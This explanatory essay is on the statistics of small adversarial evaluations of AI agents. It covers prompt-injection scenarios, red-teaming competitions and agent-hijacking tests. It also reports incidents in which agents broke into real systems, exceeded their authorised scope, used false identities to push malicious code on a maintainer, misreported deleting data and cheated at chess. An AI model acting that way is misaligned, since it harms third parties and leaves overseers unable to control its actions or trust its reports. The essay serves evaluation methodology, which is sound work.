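# What small adversarial evaluations of AI agents can show: directional and statistically generalisable results

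## What "directional" and "statistically generalisable" mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as reading an inbox, querying a database, running code or paying an invoice. Because its mistakes can include wrong payments and leaked files, evaluators run adversarial evaluations, in which they choose inputs intended to make the agent fail and count how often it does. Many of these evaluations are small, with a few dozen attempts over a handful of situations, and evaluators often call the results "directional". A "statistically generalisable" result is an estimate with a justified margin of error for a stated set of situations. The two terms are not quite opposites, though readers tend to treat them that way, and "directional" has two meanings that call for different remedies.

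### Agents, scenarios and runs

The simplest agent is a single model that takes a request and acts on it. Software samples the model's output from a probability distribution, one piece of text at a time, so the same input can produce different behaviour. For example, the agent may refuse to forward a customer's file at ten o'clock and forward it at eleven, even though nobody has changed anything. This is why it is called a probabilistic assistant.

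A multi-agent system has several model instances with separate roles that pass messages or work to one another. For example, one drafts a plan, another checks it, and a third carries it out. Fixed rules often govern these exchanges. A multi-agent system built from language models is also probabilistic, apart from its fixed rules. A rule that blocks every payment above £500 until the checker approves it will treat identical messages the same way, but the model that writes the message and the model that decides whether to approve it may each act differently on the next attempt.

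Setting the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) to zero does not reliably remove the variation. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of attacks on multi-agent trading systems, warns that such pipelines may vary even then. The study reran 31 test conditions three times each on the same 50 cases, and the share of successful attacks differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions.

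A scenario is one test situation, with its task, tools, starting state and form of attack or pressure. A run is one complete attempt by one system at one scenario. Terms differ between papers. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) use "scenario" only for the tools and the starting state, call the specific task an "instance", and call a single attempt a "sample".

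The failure rate is the share of runs in which the system fails, as the test defines failure. Most authors call this the "attack success rate" when an attacker causes the failure. For example, in the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, a successful attack is a "breach". Breaches fall into five categories, from leaking the agent's hidden instructions to making a tool call that exceeds its authority. A second language model decides whether a breach occurred by scoring the whole conversation and the record of tool calls.

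### Two meanings of "directional"

AI evaluators probably borrowed the word "directional" from market research. Wolters Kluwer's *Without market research you will miss valuable opportunities* says that focus groups indicate "only directional trends", whereas blind product tests can reach 90 to 95 per cent confidence. An open marketing textbook from CAUL, a council of university librarians, similarly says that directional information helps an organisation tell whether it is on the right track. Some survey bodies set the boundary by the number of respondents. In its *Data Guide*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tells users of its survey data to be cautious with percentages based on fewer than 50 respondents, because so few people are not a wide enough cross-section of the population. It withholds figures based on nine or fewer.

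Sellers of research can be less careful. GLG's *When Statistical Significance Just Isn’t…Significant* says that directional data from a small sample is "often enough to help you feel confident". But a reader can feel as confident in a result from a sample of twelve as in one from a sample of twelve hundred, so that confidence doesn't show that the result generalises.

Small adversarial evaluations are similar to pilot studies in medicine, which are small trials that researchers run before (or instead of) a full one. The abstract of *Internet-based intervention compared to brief intervention for smoking cessation in Brazil* gives a typical result. The internet programme did slightly better at getting people to stop smoking, and the brief intervention did better at reducing the number of cigarettes per day, but the small difference between them was not statistically significant. Which intervention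 appeared better depended on the outcome considered.

Pilots often have another purpose. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested an eight-agent system for helping people write prompts, to check that the system behaved as specified and that the measurements worked. The paper reports effect sizes because leaving them out would have been selective, but says they are not expected to replicate at that magnitude.

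In the first sense, a directional result suggests which way a difference goes without establishing its size or showing that it holds beyond the cases tested. The limitation comes from having too few observations. *AURA* (2026), a study of agents in simulated settings, used eight human raters, who leaned the same way, and presents its statistics as evidence of a large effect whose exact size remains quite uncertain. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses "directional findings" to mean the results of a small evaluation by people, which it reports alongside a larger analysis with a language model as judge.

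The definition uses "suggests" because a small sample can get the sign of a difference wrong as well as its size. It can also hide a real difference. The statistician Leeza Slessareva points out to market researchers that a non-significant result may be an artefact of a small sample, so it does not show that the difference is unimportant.

In the second sense, a score is directional because it depends on the version of the software that produced it, even if the sample is large. The documentation for Strands Agents' experimental red-teaming (adversarial testing) module advises users to "treat absolute numbers as directional" because scores may shift between versions. Suppose someone ran ten thousand attacks with one version and found a breach rate of 31 per cent. The sampling error would be small, but the figure would still be directional in this sense because next month's version, with a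 different judge prompt, might give the same agent a rate of 22 per cent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the attacker's assumed goals and abilities) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

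More observations help with the first problem but not the second. To address the second, the evaluator has to hold the set-up fixed, compare systems only within it, and then vary it deliberately to see which conclusions still hold. The ordering of two systems often holds up better than their separate rates, but the evaluator has to check this. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents in public-service settings, found that the rates for individual models changed with the wording of the prompts and between repeated runs. The paper stands by the direction of its contrasts but treats the rates as conditional on the exact prompts.

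Many small studies are directional in both senses at once, and the word alone does not tell a reader which problem the author had in mind. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results from a joint exercise in which agents passed at best about 60 to 70 per cent of safety tests, on a few combinations of model and risk, against about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise. The data sets were limited in size. The two exercises also differed in their models, their topics and the amount of data. The conclusion, that the results "may directionally indicate" greater safety challenges in agentic tasks, has to carry both reservations. (Statisticians also speak of a "directional hypothesis", one that predicts the sign of a difference in advance. That is a third use, and it implies nothing about the quality of the evidence.)

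### Generalising to a population, and to a mechanism

Statistical generalisation is an inference from a sample to a stated population. *Generalization in quantitative and qualitative research* (Polit and Beck, 2010) describes the classical procedure, following Firestone's 1993 typology. The researcher specifies the population the conclusion is about, then draws a random sample from it, so that every member has a known chance of selection. The standard calculations of error, including the confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate), assume that the sample was drawn this way.

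For an agent, the members of the target population are situations and not people: for instance, all the emails from suppliers that a company's purchasing agent will handle next year. The choice of population affects the answer even when the agent's behaviour is perfectly known. Milletarì and Kundu imagine a population with two tasks, one on which an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 and one on which it succeeds with probability 0.8. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is

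0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

If the proportions were swapped, the same agent would succeed 65 per cent of the time. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without a specified population.

NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from February 2026, makes the same distinction for tests of language models. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. The same data can show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

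Research rarely meets the classical standard. Polit and Beck observe that most studies of people don't use random samples, and that researchers often start with the sample they have and then define a population to fit it. Random sampling is probably even harder for agent evaluators. A health researcher can at least imagine a register of patients to sample from, but nobody has a list of all the attacks an agent will meet, and attackers deliberately invent new ones.

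A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Polit and Beck cite the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which had a very large sample but wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Kaur sets three conditions for applying a test result to deployment: enough data to distinguish a difference from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the specific attacks tested. Adding more inputs of the same kind helps only with the first condition.

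Analytic generalisation goes from cases to a theory or a mechanism. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice, and the transcripts indicate that it treated a sentence in the invoice as an order from its user. The evaluator can then propose that this agent does not separate the material it reads from the instructions it should follow. If so, the agent should have similar trouble with web pages and calendar entries, which the evaluator can test. For this purpose, a handful of well-chosen cases may be more useful than a hundred similar ones. Polit and Beck recommend cases that differ in the respects likely to matter, and also deviant cases, which show where an explanation fails.

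Analytic generalisation cannot supply a rate. The evaluator of the forged invoice may have found a real weakness without knowing whether it would cause trouble once a day or once a decade. Analytic generalisation can also go wrong, and Polit and Beck cite a warning against stopping at the first "aha", when an explanation feels complete but nobody has yet tried to disprove it.

The third type in Firestone's typology is transferability, in which readers judge whether a study's setting is similar enough to their own for the findings to apply. They can do this only if the researchers have described the setting in detail. For example, a security team with a different mail system and different tools needs to know exactly what the tested agent could see and do.

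### The law of small numbers

The word "directional" can do harm because, as evidence from psychology suggests, small samples look more reliable than they are. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, first printed in 1971, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) report a question they put to people at meetings of mathematical psychologists and of the American Psychological Association. An experiment on 20 subjects has given a significant result in favour of a theory (z = 2.23, where a two-tailed test requires 1.96). The experimenter now tests another 10 subjects. How likely is it that these 10, taken separately, will give a significant result on a one-tailed test?

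The median answer was 0.85. To see how far off that is, assume generously that the true effect is exactly as large as the first 20 subjects made it look. The expected z value shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for 10 subjects it is

2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58.

A one-tailed test requires 1.645. The expected result is just below that threshold, so the chance of a significant result is about 0.47. These respondents had training in research, yet they seem to have assumed that the first sample closely matched the population and that the second would too. The name "law of small numbers" plays on the law of large numbers, which states that large samples tend to resemble the population they come from, because people expect the same of small samples.

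*Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) also reports this bias, in later experiments with money at stake. Participants exaggerated how often short sequences of coin flips come out balanced between heads and tails. Six flips of a fair coin split three and three only 31 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent of the time they are at least as lopsided as five to one. An agent that fails half its runs would produce the same spread in sets of six independent runs, and a reader who saw one failure in six could conclude that it was fairly safe. Participants also underestimated the reliability of large samples. If evaluators share both habits, they will overvalue the small study they have and undervalue a larger one.

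### Why agent studies stay small

Evaluations are small mostly because runs cost money. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, a post from Ethiack, a company that tests agents on breaking into computer systems, says that enough runs for strong statistical confidence are often too expensive, so comparisons frequently rest on a few. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), a study of conversational agents, warns that the cost of access to commercial models may keep others from repeating its work in full, and that some of its own results rest on very few data points. Even purpose-built security benchmarks have few runs per condition when the budget must cover many combinations. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) has 21 scenarios, but most of its test conditions with frontier models contain five runs each.

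Environments cost money too. For every new scenario, somebody has to build the mailbox, records and tools, make them respond plausibly, and reset them after each run. Somebody also has to review what the agent did. Language models can do part of this review, but in the joint exercise that UK AISI published, the safety judgements of two models differed from those of human reviewers in roughly 23 and 28 per cent of cases.

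The number of transcripts is the number of scenarios multiplied by the runs per scenario and the number of systems. Five scenarios with six runs for each of two systems produce 60 transcripts. Fifty scenarios produce 600 and require building 45 more environments. Each run of a multi-agent system may also involve several models, which adds to the cost.

### An invented example

The following data set is invented, but its size is typical of such studies. A company wants an agent to handle its purchasing. The agent can read email, look up supplier and customer records, and make payments. The company tests a single assistant and a multi-agent system with a planner, a checker and an executor. In the multi-agent system, a fixed rule sends every payment to the checker first. Each system attempts each of five scenarios six times. A run counts as a failure if the system violates company policy by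 making a payment, disclosing information or skipping a step.

| Scenario | Attack or pressure | Assistant: failures in 6 runs | Multi-agent system: failures in 6 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | An email in the finance director's name demands an urgent payment | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | A customer asks, over several messages, for another customer's records | 2 | 2 |
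| 4 | A supplier's web page contains an instruction to send it login details | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A deadline makes it convenient to skip a required form | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14 of 30** | **5 of 30** |

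## Choosing a claim that a few dozen runs can support

The company with the purchasing agent has 60 transcripts, 30 for each system. Its evaluators might use them to support any of five claims, listed here roughly in order of the evidence each one needs:

1. The assistant can pay the wrong account after reading an invoice with a hidden instruction.
2. It does this because it treats text in the invoice as an order from its user.
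3. It fails in about 47 per cent of runs on these five scenarios.
4. The multi-agent system fails less often than the assistant on these five scenarios.
5. The multi-agent system would fail less often across all the purchasing work the company might give it.

The order is rough, since an evaluator can measure a rate without knowing the mechanism behind it. But evaluators can easily move from a claim near the top of the list to one near the bottom without collecting new evidence.

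### That a failure can happen

The first claim is that the assistant pays the wrong account in at least one run. A transcript of one such run proves it, even if the sample is small and the evaluator wrote the invoice to cause trouble. This is called an existence proof. The assistant failed all six runs of scenario 1, but the first failure was enough to prove the claim.

The opposite claim, that a failure cannot happen, covers every possible run, including all those that nobody has tried. Neither system skipped the required form in scenario 5. But if the assistant's true failure rate there were 10 per cent, it would still get through six runs without a failure more than half the time:

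0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

More runs without a failure lower the failure rate that an agent could plausibly still have (a later section calculates the bound), but never to zero. An agent that fails on average once in a thousand attempts has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand runs without failing. Proving that a failure is impossible requires evidence from the system's design. For example, an evaluator can establish that an agent cannot pay anybody by checking that its permissions give it no access to the payment system.

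An existence proof needs a good record. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at UK AISI, describes a case that lacked one. OpenAI reported that, in its tests of GPT-4, the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and to deceive the worker into solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software). The story became famous, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell what other hints the researcher gave, and it is hard to say what the model did by itself.

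A useful record includes the exact inputs, the model version, every tool call, everything people did during the run, and the state of the accounts and files before and after it.

### Eleven case studies of live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) is the clearest recent example of a study built on existence proofs. Twenty AI researchers had two weeks to use six agents, stress-test them and try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. They had email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

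The paper presents eleven representative case studies and some failed attacks, and reports at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, and after asking for confirmation, it reset its email client, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. This is why the record has to include the state of the system as well as the agent's account of it. In another case, an agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed the same number when the person asked it to forward the whole email thread.

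Shapira and colleagues claim to have established that critical vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, and a single counterexample is enough to establish this. They say they did not set out to estimate failure rates, and they don't claim that the failures cannot be fixed. They acknowledge that their set-up departs from OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels.

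These limits are about right. The eleven cases shouldn't be used as the numerator of a failure rate, because the researchers improvised their attacks and the authors then selected which cases to write up. It is harder to assess whether the set-up is "realistic". The case studies show that agents configured this way can fail, but not how many people configure them this way. Some people surely ignore security recommendations, so the set-up isn't absurd.

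Failed attacks are also informative. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), one agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher reframed the request several times. But one agent's refusal is weak evidence about how another will behave. When a researcher asked two agents that used the same model to move a file, one refused and the other complied, so an evaluator who tested only the first would have recorded a pass. Their different conversation histories may explain why they responded differently.

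An agent can also pass a test for a bad reason. A researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rejected this false story, but they checked it by asking the owner on Discord. If an impostor really had controlled that account, he would have reassured them.

### That it happens by a particular mechanism

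Case studies are a good source of explanations. The OpenClaw study suggests, for example, that agents are vulnerable because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text, and because the agents lack a clear representation of whom they serve. To test such an explanation, an evaluator has to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same.

Suppose the company runs scenario 1 another six times with the hidden instruction removed from the invoice, and the assistant pays the correct account every time. The twelve runs now include six failures, all in the group with the instruction. If the instruction made no difference, the chance of all six failures landing in that group would be 1 in 924. So a dozen runs can be enough to show that the instruction causes the wrong payment when the effect is this large.

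It would still not show that the assistant mistakes the instruction for an order from its user. The assistant might accept any plausible change of bank details. The evaluator could separate these explanations with a third version of the invoice that gives the new account number as ordinary information, without any instruction.

Anthropic used a more elaborate version of this method to investigate three incidents, comprising six runs, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. (It has not yet examined a fourth incident as closely.) The exercises should have been offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models believed the targets were part of a simulation, since this claim appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning.

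Researchers then restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, edited the evidence the models could see, and checked whether their actions changed. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on what the models said to make such strong claims about what they believed.

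A third model had stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real, but when the researchers restarted it, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The six runs showed behaviour that needed explaining, but most of the evidence about its causes came from the reruns. Even then, Anthropic could not find a single root cause in how it had trained the models.

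### That it happens at a certain rate on these scenarios

Calculating a failure rate requires a fixed set of attempts and a rule for counting failures. The assistant failed in 14 of 30 runs, or 47 per cent. That figure is exact for those 30 runs, but it has a wide margin of error as an estimate of how often the assistant would fail if the company repeated the same five scenarios indefinitely.

Counting can go wrong before anyone calculates a margin of error. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The evaluators gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get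 malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The report gives the number of runs and actions for the two models involved, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
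| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

The 17 actions were not independent observations, so dividing 17 by 43 does not show that Mythos 5 misbehaved about 40 per cent of the time. An agent that decides to win over a stranger with a false identity will probably create an account, send a message, and send another when the first one fails. A reviewer can count these as three actions or as one, though they all follow from the same decision. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

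Runs are a better unit to count than actions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3 per cent. The strongest sign of a general tendency in Mythos 5 is that four runs independently arrived at the same technique for exposing attack tools to the public internet. This is better evidence of a tendency than a dozen actions in one run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes this finding from the institute's technical report.

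Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. If the first agent had removed them, some of the later failures might not have happened. OpenAI (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. An error in the task prompt led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope, so the runs with that error shared a cause unrelated to the model.

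The institute's conclusions are close to an existence claim. It describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" and says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the 21 per cent to ordinary use, but even unsurprising attacks show that the behaviour is possible. The faulty prompts don't explain everything either. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

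Rates also vary widely between tests that sound alike. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs in another set of the institute's security evaluations, where cheating meant taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. In a test that OpenAI built around difficult or impossible tasks, the same model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time. The rate in the July exercise was 3 per cent, for the same model and roughly the same kind of failure. These rates are compatible because the tasks, permissions and definitions all differed.

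A very large denominator can also be misleading. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents and found only the four it already knew of. Four in 481 million does not measure how often its models fail under pressure, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anything. Only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access to need a second look.

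### That one system fails less than another

The fourth claim requires both systems to face the same scenarios under the same conditions, as they do in the purchasing study. It still needs a test of the difference to show how easily chance could produce a gap as large as 14 failures to 5.

The July exercise is weaker evidence for a comparison between models, even though it had twice as many runs. The institute designed it to compare an old cyber range with a new one, not to measure how often models exceed their scope, and noticed the unsanctioned actions only because its security team detected unusual data leaving the system. If Mythos 5 happened to receive more of the faulty prompts, or to run after another agent had left useful accounts behind, those circumstances would explain part of the gap between its 21 per cent and the 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

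The fifth claim concerns a wider population, and the number of runs is no longer the main problem. In the purchasing study, the entire difference between the systems comes from the two scenarios that involve a payment. In those scenarios, the assistant failed 11 of 12 runs and the multi-agent system failed 2 of 12. In the other three scenarios, each system failed 3 of 18 runs. The fixed rule that sends every payment to the checker is a plausible reason for the difference, but the study didn't test it.

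Payment attacks make up 40 per cent of the test. If they made up only 10 per cent of the attacks that the company will actually face, and each system's rates stayed the same, the assistant would fail

0.1 × (11/12) + 0.9 × (3/18) ≈ 24 per cent

of the time, and the multi-agent system about 17 per cent. A gap of 30 percentage points would shrink to less than 8. The company doesn't know the true mix, and it has only five scenarios to represent everything that might happen. Another six runs of each would not help with either problem.

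Even a perfect score may not carry over to another test. In OpenAI's test of difficult or impossible tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. But when UK AISI tested Astra in simulated environments, it carried out malicious actions up to 12 per cent of the time in cases where it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. OpenAI's result shows that Astra behaved better than Sol on that test, but not that Astra stays within scope in general.

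Anthropic is more careful with a similar comparison. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic hesitates to say how far the results apply to the real world.

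### The dispute over anecdotal evidence

Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on existence proofs. Summerfield and colleagues make this criticism of research on AI "scheming", by which they mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

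The critics complain that AI researchers often present striking transcripts instead of rates, hypotheses and control conditions. In one study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but we would expect the same result if the models were simply following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. The critics accept the finding for one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. They also object to comparing models against perfect behaviour, because any system with random outputs will sometimes fall short of it without malign intent.

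They ask researchers to accompany each example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a description of the circumstances, not to stop publishing examples. They also recognise that many authors add the right caveats. One study of simulated insider trading presents its result as an "existence proof" and draws no conclusions about likelihood. But other people then cite such papers as firmer evidence than they are.

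A single severe failure can justify action before anybody knows the failure rate. In July, for example, UK AISI stopped every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models within about an hour of the alert. Waiting for a reliable estimate would have let agents approach more strangers. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe their study as an early warning, intended to find unknown problems before large-scale deployment.

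Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this reply and reject two versions of it. They argue that anecdotes are not enough even for worst-case scenarios, because one event might be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and we can tell which only from a pattern of such calls. They also argue that grave danger does not justify a lower standard of proof, because the importance of an outcome should not change how we assess the evidence for it.

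Both answers seem right, but they are about what to believe, and the reply is mainly about what to do. Suppose that confirming new bank details by telephone would cost the company £5,000 a year, and that a payment to a fraudster would cost it £20,000. The calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such payment every four years. To decide, the manager needs some reason to think that fraudsters will send such invoices, and she needs evidence that the assistant falls for them, which scenario 1 provides. She doesn't need a precise failure rate. She would need to know much more about the rate if the proposal were to scrap the agent at a cost of £2 million.

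The tennis example also depends on the claim being about intent. A single replay can prove that the player's call was wrong, but one bad call can't show whether he cheated, because cheating is about why he made it. Similarly, one transcript can prove that an agent paid a forged invoice, but "the agent schemed" is a claim about mechanism and needs the controls that the critics ask for.

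## Choosing the scenarios, the number of attempts and the scoring

The assistant's failure rate of 47 per cent depends on which scenarios the purchasing company's evaluators chose, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored the transcripts. With different choices, the same assistant's failure rate might have been 5 or 90 per cent.

### What a rate means when evaluators choose scenarios to cause failure

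In scenario 1, where an invoice contains a hidden instruction, the assistant failed every run. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the company's real invoices contains such an instruction, and that the assistant always obeys it but handles every other invoice correctly. It would then pay the wrong account on 0.01 per cent of real invoices, compared with 100 per cent in the test, which used only the poisoned invoice. To calculate the real rate from the test result, the company needs to know how often attackers send such invoices, which it cannot learn by running the test more times.

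The rate isn't a worst case either, since real attackers may be better than the evaluators. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these tests, the agent does an ordinary office task and meets data containing an attacker's instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the same agent. The 11 per cent rate measured only the agent's resistance to existing attacks.

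### Hand-picked scenarios

Most small studies use scenarios that the evaluators wrote or selected. These scenarios are good for finding failures and for comparing systems on the same tasks. The average failure rate on them is harder to interpret, because it partly reflects how difficult the evaluators made the test.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, the benchmark with 21 scenarios, gives an unusually open account of how its scenarios were chosen. In each of its "battles", one language model tries to manipulate another into breaking a rule. The authors ran trial battles and revised the scenarios, aiming for the attacker to win 30 to 70 per cent of the time when the same model plays both sides. This is sensible for comparing models, because a scenario that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But because the scenarios were revised with that range in mind, it would be odd to report the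 attacker's average win rate as a discovery about how vulnerable models are. The trial battles used GPT models, which the authors say may have influenced which weaknesses the benchmark covers.

Sometimes a hand-picked scenario doesn't test for a failure at all. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answered it would fail the test without doing anything wrong. They also judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category, where the earlier study had reported its highest jailbreak success rate, over 80 per cent.

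### Attacks that have already worked

Evaluators can also collect attacks that succeeded before and rerun them. This takes little effort and is a good way to check whether a known weakness has gone away. The resulting attack success rates are high because attacks that failed before were left out.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) shows how strongly the selection of attacks can affect a benchmark's results. It describes a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 agents in 44 hand-written scenarios. Roughly 62,000 attempts (3.4 per cent) succeeded, and the organisers selected 4,700 of these successful attacks to make a benchmark. With a single query from the benchmark, models violated their policies in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and with ten queries most models did so in nearly all of them.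 The models are old now, but selection will affect the results of any benchmark built this way.

An attack that worked once may also have been lucky. *Adaptive Adversaries* replayed 62 successful sequences of attack messages, three times each, against the model each had originally beaten. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials, or 67 per cent. Against the other two models, the same sequences succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials.

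This makes it unfair to compare systems using recycled attacks, unless the evaluator accounts for where the attacks came from. In the same replays, attacks succeeded in 61 per cent of all trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more than half of the attack sequences had originally been found by attacking Gemini. Excluding those sequences lowered the success rate to 40 per cent. Excluding the attacks found against Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the rate against that model from 11 to 3 per cent. If the purchasing company had collected its scenarios from the assistant's past mistakes, the multi-agent system would have had a similar advantage.

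CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in a follow-up to the 2025 competition, attacks developed on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. So an old attack's failure against a new agent may show only that the attack was developed on a weaker model.

### Scenarios drawn at random

Nobody has a list of future attacks to draw from, but the purchasing company does have last year's supplier emails. It could draw 50 of them at random, insert the same hidden instruction into each, and run the assistant on them to estimate how often this instruction works across its ordinary supplier emails. This estimate is narrower than an overall failure rate for the assistant, but the sample can support it.

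CAISI similarly developed its attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then measured them on the tasks it had held back, which produced the 81 per cent figure. Holding tasks back prevents an attack from scoring well merely because it was tuned to the tasks used to develop it. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. But only the tasks were chosen at random. The attacks came from one group of skilled people who had set out to break this model, and a different group might have done better or worse.

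Without random selection, two papers can also report results on the "same" data set while having few requests in common, and readers can't detect this afterwards. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that researchers often test only part of a published set of harmful requests, sometimes as few as 40, and that many papers barely explain the choice.

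Beyer and colleagues note that 100 carefully chosen questions can approximate a model's score on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. But researchers could select those questions because they already had results for the whole test. Someone writing the first five scenarios for a purchasing agent has no such results to check them against.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

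1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

So an evaluator could describe the same agent as resisting 95 per cent of attacks or as being compromised by 64 per cent of attackers. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and readers learn little from either unless the paper also gives the number of attempts.

The choice of scoring measure can even remove a difference between systems. In the purchasing study, the assistant failed 14 of 30 runs and the multi-agent system failed 5. If we instead count the scenarios in which a system failed at least once in six runs, both systems failed in four out of five.

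CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts. For five malicious tasks, such as sending a security code to a stranger, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent (presumably counting an attack as successful if any of the attempts worked). This is a large increase, but the formula predicts almost 100 per cent, since 25 independent attempts, each with a 57 per cent chance of success, would almost never all fail.

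### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula fails here because the cases differ in difficulty. Some attacks work almost every time and others hardly ever do, so repetition helps only with those in between. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point that the success rate over many attempts depends on how the chances are spread across cases as well as on their average. Three invented agents, each with an average success rate of 5 per cent for a single attempt, show how much this matters:

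| How the 5 per cent arises | Success within 20 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Every scenario has a 5 per cent chance | 64 per cent |
| Half have a 10 per cent chance, half have none | 44 per cent |
| One in 20 always fails, the rest never do | 5 per cent |

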